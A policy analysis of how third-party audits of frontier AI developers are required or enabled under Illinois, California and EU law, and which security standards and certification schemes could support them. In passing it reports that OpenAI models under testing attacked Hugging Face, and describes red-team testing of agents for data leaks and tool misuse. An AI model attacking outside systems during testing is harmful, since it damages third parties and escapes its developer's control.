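Suppose the auditor finds that 60 people could read the weights when the framework allows 40. She records a material deviation, names the systems involved and recommends a fix. The company has a fair reason to redact the systems' names, which could help thieves, but it might also redact the number 60, and perhaps the whole finding, for the same reason. The Attorney General would then know that something about cybersecurity had been redacted, but might not know that the company had broken the law. A lawsuit could probably force the company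 to disclose the full report, but he would first need enough evidence to decide that a lawsuit was worth bringing.

The Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes. The exemption also weakens the case for redacting the state's copy, since officials could hold the full text without having to release it.

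Anthropic has proposed a framework in which independent evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report and judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill. In Illinois, nobody is responsible for judging redactions unless the Attorney General takes on that role.

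### Fines in Illinois

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it skips the audit, breaks its own framework, makes a forbidden false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General can sue.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk only 0.015% of it on a repeat violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit could pay no more in fines than that audit would have cost.

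The temptation to skip the audit is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests. Customers and journalists would easily notice a missing audit, the second fine could be three times larger, and a court might count several violations. A company that wanted to save money could more safely hire a cheap, undemanding auditor, which the Act does little to prevent.

The penalty section also authorises only monetary penalties. It does not let the Attorney General order a developer to reduce the number of people with access to its weights, though the Act leaves other laws intact, including any that allow a court to issue such an order. The developer need not adopt the auditor's recommendations.

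### Compliance and safety

Even in a demanding Illinois audit, the auditor only has to report whether the developer did what Section 10 and its own framework required, not whether the model is safe to release or the framework is strict enough. A developer could therefore receive a favourable report for following a framework that promises only weak security.

In a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with airplanes. He argues that qualified third parties should test the models themselves for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the authorities should block or reverse a release that falls short. His proposal addresses the danger directly, but it requires agreed standards for what counts as safe, and those barely exist.

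The main defence of the Illinois approach is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules, which is why the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Like the general case for delaying binding rules, this defence is weaker for security, where Illinois could have required a few established measures, such as a complete list of everywhere the model weights are stored.

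### Why California started with the auditors

California's legislature considered audit requirements several times before 2026. The committee's analysis lists bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots that required audits in early versions but not in the final text. By July 2026, California had not enacted any bill requiring an independent audit of AI.

In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that auditors had no common procedures, no professional discipline and too few resources for complex work. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

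On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to build a system for outside audits of AI. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

### SB 813 and the independent verification organisation

The first law creates a state designation for expert AI auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary and the first in the nation. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application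 rules and criteria.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it would assess. An IVO may charge a company market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible, because an auditor with copies of a developer's access records is an attractive target for thieves.

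CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the original bill would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

A later version would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and one for going well beyond them. The legislature removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August, according to a letter from BSA, a trade association for software companies. California will therefore decide who is qualified to assess an AI system without defining what a good system is. Each IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could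 examine the same developer against different criteria.

A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure an insurer or to have evidence ready for a lawsuit. It is uncertain whether many will, since the designation does not guarantee the developer any legal benefit.

### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

The second law is stricter about auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. Such an audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer keeps to a 40-person limit in its SB 53 framework would probably be covered, but a test of how well a model writes poetry would not be.

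Under the text published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by supplying contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that explains which standards it applies and why its methods are reliable. Registration does not involve an examination, and the state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The public can read everything the auditor submits except redacted trade secrets, and anyone can report misconduct.

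The rules on conduct go well beyond those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

- check a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran for the client;
- use staff who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months;
- let anyone on the audit seek or negotiate a job with the client while the work continues;
- punish or silence its own employees for reporting violations.

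If these rules had applied, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company would have had to stop the talks or leave the team. But an auditor can still accept a job with the audited company the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill required a 12-month wait, but lawmakers removed it.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a signed report that describes the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Disclosing the limits is valuable because a developer could otherwise present a favourable report without revealing that the auditor never saw the permission records. However, nothing in AB 1405 requires the client to show the report to anyone else.

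The law generally treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board. Other auditors can lose their registration after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer them to the Attorney General. The law sets no fine. Losing registration could ruin a small specialist firm, while a large accounting firm that lost its AI work would still have plenty of other business.

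### A stronger bill in California

On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would require outside oversight of developers. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) summarises the bill as an expansion of SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, so these developers would no longer choose their own assessors.

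AB 1 defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales, which the Illinois definition does not. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

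Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have to report serious incidents to the state within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. State officials could also issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The penalties in the Illinois Act could not stop a training run.

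A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, doing research, and serving customers. To verify the reports, assessors would have to account for a company's chips much as an AAL-3 auditor would, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically hard. SB 27 would also let the state limit the computing that developers use for frontier research.

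Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, sponsors both bills. Mowshowitz also supports them. He expects critics to call the bills a gift to established companies, but argues that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the leading developers. The legislature can still change or reject either bill, as it did with the audit requirement in SB 53.

Virginia's HB 797 and a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also deal with independent verification organisations (IVOs). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft in June 2026, but nobody has formally introduced it. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would retain one twice a year. According to the committee's analysis, these IVOs would have access to personnel as well as records, and would assess whether a developer's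 framework was adequate. Those two provisions would fill the most important gaps in the Illinois audit.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. The Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to choose among job applicants, a bank uses it to judge someone's credit, or a manufacturer builds it into a medical device as a safety component. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

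For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, the provider checks its own work. It reviews its quality system and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. No outsider has to examine the system or its documents before it goes on the market, although national authorities can investigate later.

Outside certification comes from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The Act requires one in two main situations:

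- The system identifies or categorises people by their faces or other physical traits, and the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or none are available.
- The AI is part of a product, such as a higher-risk medical device, for which older EU law already requires outside assessment.

A notified body reviews the provider's documents and quality system, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, which is stricter than Illinois's rule. It must not advise on the systems it assesses. The provider still normally chooses and pays the notified body.

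This arrangement offers little help with a frontier developer's security. If a chatbot and a medical device use the same model, an insurer cannot learn from the device's certificate who can copy the model's weights. European lawmakers also postponed the rules in 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

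### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The Act itself does not require an outsider to carry out any of the evaluations.

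The requirement for outside evaluators appears in the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, and companies that refuse must show this by other means. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

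Signatories to the code promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. A company need not hire evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to help the supply grow.

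Each company's security commitments must cover at least insiders and hostile outsiders who do not work for a state. The company must keep a register of the devices and places that hold the weights, restrict and monitor access to them, and encrypt the files. An assessor checking the 40 names would want that register. But the external evaluators mainly test models, and the company decides how to describe its defences in its report to the EU's AI Office.

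The AI Office, part of the Commission, receives these reports without the commercial redactions that Illinois allows. Only national security law can justify redacting parts of them. The regulator is therefore much more likely to notice, for example, that 60 people have access when the company promised 40.

Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has also been able to demand documents, require access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that comes to about $600 million, or 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025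 have until August 2027 to comply.

Europe therefore places a weaker duty on developers to use outside reviewers than Illinois does, but it has a stronger regulator. A developer facing the Commission has to consider that an inspector may reach her own conclusion about the model, whereas Illinois officials mainly read the report of an auditor the developer chose.

### The laws compared

The table includes two proposals, marked as such. Dates are when the main duty begins.

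| Law | Must a developer use an outsider? | Who may do the work | What they judge | Who receives the result | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, 2028 | Yes, every year if revenue exceeds $500 million | A competent auditor the developer chooses | Compliance with Section 10 and the developer's framework | The state and public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
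| California SB 813, criteria due 2028 | No | An IVO the state has designated, if the developer wants one | Risks, by the IVO's own methods | The client; the state gets a yearly report on the IVO's methods | The IVO can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405, 2029 | No | Registered auditors only | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
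| California AB 1 (proposed) | Yes, if research spending exceeds $100 million a year | Evaluators the state assigns | Catastrophic risks and safeguards | The bill provides for state oversight | Emergency orders, including suspension of a model |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year for large developers | IVOs with a federal licence | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | The federal centre | Referral to the US Attorney General |
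| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, 2027 and 2028 | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | A notified body | The Act's requirements for the system | The provider, which needs the certificate to sell | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models, 2025 | Under the code, with exceptions | Qualified external evaluators; the Commission's own experts | Systemic risk | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall |

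### The objection about fragmentation

BSA opposed both California laws, arguing that they would create a California-specific regime for auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). In its letter, BSA welcomed the August amendments but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

By 2029 a developer might have one team checking its framework for Illinois, a registered auditor examining its controls for California, and external evaluators testing its models under the European code. Its engineers could end up explaining the same access records three times, and each extra team would add outsiders who might leak them. Small auditors would also be at a disadvantage, since a firm with ten employees can afford fewer registrations than a global accounting network.

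Supporters can respond that the state laws closely resemble each other. The committee's analysis describes the Illinois Act as largely mirroring California's SB 53 apart from the audit, so one search for copies of the weights could support more than one report. They can also point to SB 813, which tells the state agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for similar purposes if they meet its requirements. Illinois also forbids its cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

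The industry's arguments also conflict. Some trade groups objected to audits because auditors had no credentials or accountability, and BSA then said it was too early for a state to set criteria for the best auditors. Waiting for international standards would make sense if they were nearly ready and covered frontier developers, but if they take five years, developers will keep choosing auditors by their own criteria in the meantime.

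Two of the companies that would bear the cost, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the committee's analysis. OpenAI also supported both California laws, Xinhua reports, while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. This support is only moderate evidence that the burden is light, because both companies can afford expenses that a smaller competitor could not.

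Under today's laws, the objection seems weak as a defence of frontier developers but stronger as a warning about the supply of auditors. It would be stronger overall if state laws diverged. AB 1 would use a different computing threshold from Illinois and measure company size by research spending, so the two states could end up requiring outside auditors for different companies.

Section 17 of the Illinois Act requires the state agency to identify federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the Act. To qualify, a federal rule must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it does so. If it breaks the federal rule, it also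 violates the Illinois Act, and the state's Attorney General can sue.

The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit omits. No current federal measure seems nearly as demanding. The executive order of June 2026 makes testing voluntary, and the White House accord has no stated penalty for a company that never hires an auditor.

The Great American AI Act might meet the conditions, since it would require audits twice a year. But the draft would also, for three years, override state and local laws on AI model development, Newsweek reports. It would therefore override Illinois's law even if Congress weakened the audit requirement before passing the bill.

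## Existing standards and certification schemes that could be used

Illinois tells auditors of AI developers to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which do not yet exist for frontier AI. Ordinary security auditing has established standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic already hold several certificates under them. Lawmakers, buyers and insurers could build on these schemes instead of creating new ones. Most of the schemes predate the worry that a foreign intelligence service might copy a model's weights, so their usefulness depends on what the auditors examine.

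### Standards, certifiers and accreditors

A standards body writes requirements but does not issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm, to audit it against the standard. An accreditation body, often the only one in its country, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a certificate issued in one country is recognized in others.

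Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, is an example of how separate organizations write a standard, certify companies against it, and accredit the certifiers. The standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote the standard. According to Anthropic (2025), Schellman Compliance, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate.

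The accreditor typically reads a sample of the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work, but does not repeat the audit. This resembles the PCAOB's inspections of accounting firms, except that accreditors rarely publish what they find. Payment also creates a conflict of interest at both levels, because the company chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays its accreditor.

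Nothing stops an unaccredited firm from selling ISO certificates, so a buyer should check for an accreditor's mark before reading any further.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles its AI. Senior managers must set a policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its AI risks, choose measures to control them, audit itself at planned intervals, and remove the causes of any failures it finds. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

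An annex lists 38 controls for the company to consider, such as recording where training data came from. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

If a company does not meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, and a serious one blocks the certificate until the company fixes it. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw them. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate for four named AI services. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.

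ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, and accreditors can use it to assess certifiers (ISO, 2025). According to its contents list, the standard covers conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, outsourcing, and the suspension of certificates, and includes a binding annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked calculations (ISO/IEC, 2025). Rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering quick, cheap audits, and Illinois has no such rule for its AI auditors.

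The auditor examines the management system, not the AI itself. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate attests that the company has an audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) adds that the standard does not assign technical security levels to a system's components. To examine a system in detail, an assessor would need something else, such as the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as a detailed questionnaire for working through one system step by step.

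Evidence about results is scarce. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin.

### What a buyer can learn about stolen weights

Suppose a bank plans to run its customer service on a developer's model. The bank worries that thieves will copy the weights, remove the model's refusals and use the copy to defraud its customers. The developer sends the bank a valid, accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

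The bank should first check the scope of the certificate. The developer decides what its management system covers, so it could include the chatbot and leave out the machines on which it trains new models. If a full copy of the weights is stored outside that scope, the certificate gives no assurance that the copy is protected from theft.

Even if the boundary includes every copy, the developer sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and it might rate theft as its gravest risk or a minor one. An auditor could object to a risk assessment that ignored theft, but none of the 38 controls in the annex mentions model weights or theft. The closest require the developer to document its computing resources, keep event logs at least while a system is in use, and manage its suppliers. Once the developer has chosen its controls, its own management approves the remaining risk. Two developers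 could therefore hold the same certificate even if one lets 40 people read the weights and the other lets 400, provided each had followed its own process.

The certificate still has some value to the bank, which learns that named people are responsible for AI risks, that staff have a way to report concerns, and that an outside auditor found no serious failures that remained uncorrected. A company that keeps such a system running is probably more likely to notice that a departed engineer still has a working account.

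To learn more, the bank should ask for the exact scope, the statement of applicability, the part of the risk assessment that deals with theft, and the auditor's list of nonconformities. If the developer has added controls on access to the weights, the auditor should have examined those too. But the standard requires the developer to share its list of controls with interested parties only "as appropriate", so the developer could refuse. To confirm that only 40 people can read the weights, the bank needs an assessor to check.

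### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001, now in its 2022 edition, is the older and better-known standard for managing information security. Companies are certified through the same chain of certifiers and accreditors, and can fail in the same way. The two standards share a structure, so a company can run both systems together. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) recommends starting with 27001 and then adding controls for the new risks from AI.

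ISO 27001 is more useful than ISO 42001 for preventing theft of model weights. Its annex lists 93 controls, including access-rights reviews, tighter control of administrator accounts, logging, and measures against data leaks. An auditor who sampled these controls on the machines that hold the weights would check much of the routine security work that the 40-staff claim depends on.

But the company again sets the scope and decides which controls it needs. The standard doesn't limit how many people can have access, and it doesn't grade defences by the attacker they could stop, as RAND's security levels do. It also barely covers dangers specific to AI. An auditor could confirm that every change to the training data was properly approved without checking whether somebody had poisoned the web pages the data came from.

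### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, and only licensed accountants may sign the report. Every report covers security, and the service company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the integrity of its processing. The accountant judges the design of the controls as of one date in a Type 1 report, and also tests whether they worked over a period of months in a Type 2 report.

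A SOC 2 examination results in an accountant's report, not a certificate, and strictly speaking nobody passes or fails, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountant can give a qualified or adverse opinion, and a Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions found. A customer who reads the whole report can learn far more from it than from an ISO certificate, which is usually a page or two long. OpenAI makes its reports available to customers, including one that covers the first half of 2025.

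Of the existing schemes, SOC 2 is closest to the assurance that ISAE 3000 describes, and it could be used to check the 40-staff claim. The developer would state that only people on a named list can access the weights and that it reviews the list every month. An accountant would test this control over six months.

The weakness is again the boundary, because the company describes the system that the accountant examines. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products covered by its SOC 2 report and two ISO certificates, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the service through which developers reach its models. The list does not include the machines on which OpenAI trains its models or tests unreleased ones. Anthropic says its list of credentials, which includes SOC 2 and both ISO standards, likewise concerns its commercial products.

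### NIST's framework and its unfinished security guidance

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is updating it. The framework sets out how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI. It is voluntary and nobody issues a certificate for it, but state lawmakers use it as a baseline for binding rules, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes. It covers risk in general and does not specify, for example, how to protect model weights.

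Two newer NIST projects deal with security directly. One applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), arranges guidance by the outcomes an organisation should achieve and covers the protection of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft in November 2026, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants asked for consistent terminology and worried about how stable the profile would be. Within weeks of that report, a presidential order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed both projects.

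The other project could matter more for an auditor. Federal agencies base their security on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* plans five overlays, including one for companies that develop AI, and names model weights among the components to protect. So far, the project page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts demand or scores loan applications. An auditor cannot yet test a frontier developer against the overlay for AI developers, which would suit it best.

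### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a finished European standard for securing AI. It sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based it on a British government code of practice and guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it.

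Many of its requirements would give an assessor something definite to check. Developers must:

- keep an inventory of their assets and of how these connect;
- separate development environments from other systems and give each user the fewest permissions that will do;
- record where public training data came from, so that they can trace poisoned data later;
- publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
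- release digital fingerprints of the model components they share.

The standard is much vaguer on model weights. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. Assessors could easily disagree about what is proportionate, so the requirement fails the IAASB's test of reliable criteria.

ETSI also separates requirements, worded with "shall", from recommendations, worded with "should". Developers must test every model they release to operators or users, but using independent testers is only recommended. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the duty to test before release would not have stopped them. The rule on separate environments would have applied, and OpenAI believed it was already following a similar one.

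The AI Standards Hub suggests that organisations cite EN 304 223 in purchasing terms and use it to prepare evidence for audits. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to cover how assessors should judge conformity, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. For now, a company can claim to follow EN 304 223 with little risk of a formal finding that it does not.

### Europe's harmonised standards

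A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A regulator can still challenge a company but has to overcome that presumption.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, including one on quality management and one on cybersecurity. The work ran late, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for these systems. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so an outside assessor can reject a system before sale only where the Act requires a notified body.

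The term can cause confusion with ISO/IEC 42001. CEN approved that standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) without changes as a European standard in March 2026. It is still not a harmonised standard, so a certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems address poisoned data and inputs designed to fool a model. But they apply only to systems that a provider puts on the market, such as a tool for screening job applicants, so they don't cover a frontier developer's unreleased models or the computers that train them.

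### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The maker specifies which threats the product should resist, or accepts a specification that governments and industry have agreed on. A licensed laboratory studies the design, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About thirty countries recognise these certificates, at least at the lower levels of scrutiny. The current edition dates from 2022.

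A product can fail the evaluation, and the laboratory examines the product itself, which management system auditors do not. However, an evaluation often takes many months and applies to one version in one configuration. If a chatbot changed every week, the evaluated version would be out of date before the laboratory had finished.

The scheme suits the equipment around a model better than the model itself. A developer could keep the encryption keys for its weights in a certified hardware module, or put a certified one-way device between its training network and the internet. Such a certificate assumes certain things about the device's surroundings, for instance that administrators are trustworthy. It would not show whether the developer had connected the device correctly or how many people knew the administrator's password.

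### The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry in which companies record their security credentials. Its AI programme is based on a list called the AI Controls Matrix. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* reports that the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, along with a 320-question questionnaire. Unlike the annex to ISO/IEC 42001, the matrix treats model theft as a separate threat.

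Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the levels of STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire about itself and can add a badge by having software grade the answers. Neither step involves an outside auditor. At Level 2, an outside assessor extends an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 engagement to the controls in the matrix. These auditors should score how maturely a company manages each area, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026).

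It is hard to fail the automated check permanently. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* describes the version for cloud services, which lets the Alliance's members resubmit their answers as often as they like and other companies up to ten times. Only the company sees its detailed grades. Resubmitting may lead a company to make real improvements, but the company could also improve only its answers.

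Readers can easily mistake one STAR level for another. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that its business products "have been evaluated by" the registry, beside a badge reading "STAR Level One Self-Assessment". The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither credential involves an audit against the 247 control objectives.

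### Government contracts as a source of force

All of these schemes are voluntary, but a customer can make one compulsory for its suppliers. The American government does this for cloud services through FedRAMP. A service that handles federal data normally needs a FedRAMP authorisation at a low, moderate or high level, depending on how sensitive the data is. The controls come from NIST's 800-53 catalogue, and outside assessors check them. The government can refuse or withdraw an authorisation.

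OpenAI lists a government version of ChatGPT Enterprise and a service giving government users access to its models as meeting FedRAMP's low and moderate levels. The assessment covers the service that handles federal data, so a copy of the same weights on a research server could fall outside it. FedRAMP could still lead to stronger rules. If NIST finishes its overlay for AI developers, agencies could require suppliers to meet it without waiting for Congress, because the overlay adapts a catalogue that FedRAMP already uses.

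The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own networks. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, and many contracts at that level require an outside assessor. At Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, government staff do the assessment. A contractor without the required level cannot win the contract, and a senior official at the company must affirm compliance every year.

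That signature creates a legal risk under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the earlier calculation, tripling the damages raises the penalty *F*, and rewarding insiders raises the chance *c* that someone exposes the breach.

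The case of the defence contractor MORSECORP, which predates CMMC, shows why the outside check matters. The company rated its own security at 104 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant it hired later put the score at minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the official record for almost a year, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, the Justice Department announced.

CMMC protects the government's information, so it would usually not cover the weights of a commercial model, even at a company with Pentagon contracts. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to build them on schemes such as CMMC. Those requirements could cover the weights of models the military uses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and put frontier AI audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest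 demands in health and defence. Such rules bind only suppliers who want government contracts, but most leading American developers want them.

### Insurance as a source of force

Insurers pay for the losses they cover, so they have a reason to check how likely those losses are. They can require a certificate before offering cover, or charge certified companies less.

For a while, many general insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, but that has begun to change. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and several large insurers have sought their own exclusions. A business that loses its ordinary cover may have to buy a special policy, and its insurer can set conditions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly,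 and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

AIUC-1 is a standard that attempts to link certification to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents that businesses sell or use. An outside auditor reviews the business's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, gives harmful answers or misuses its tools. The tests are repeated every few months, which suits a product that changes often. An agent that does badly can be refused a certificate, or its owner may pay more for insurance.

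The arrangement should discourage lenient certificates if whoever sets the standard loses money when a certified agent causes damage, but it has a short record. The company has an interest in persuading businesses that they need both products, and two of its staff are among Brundage's co-authors.

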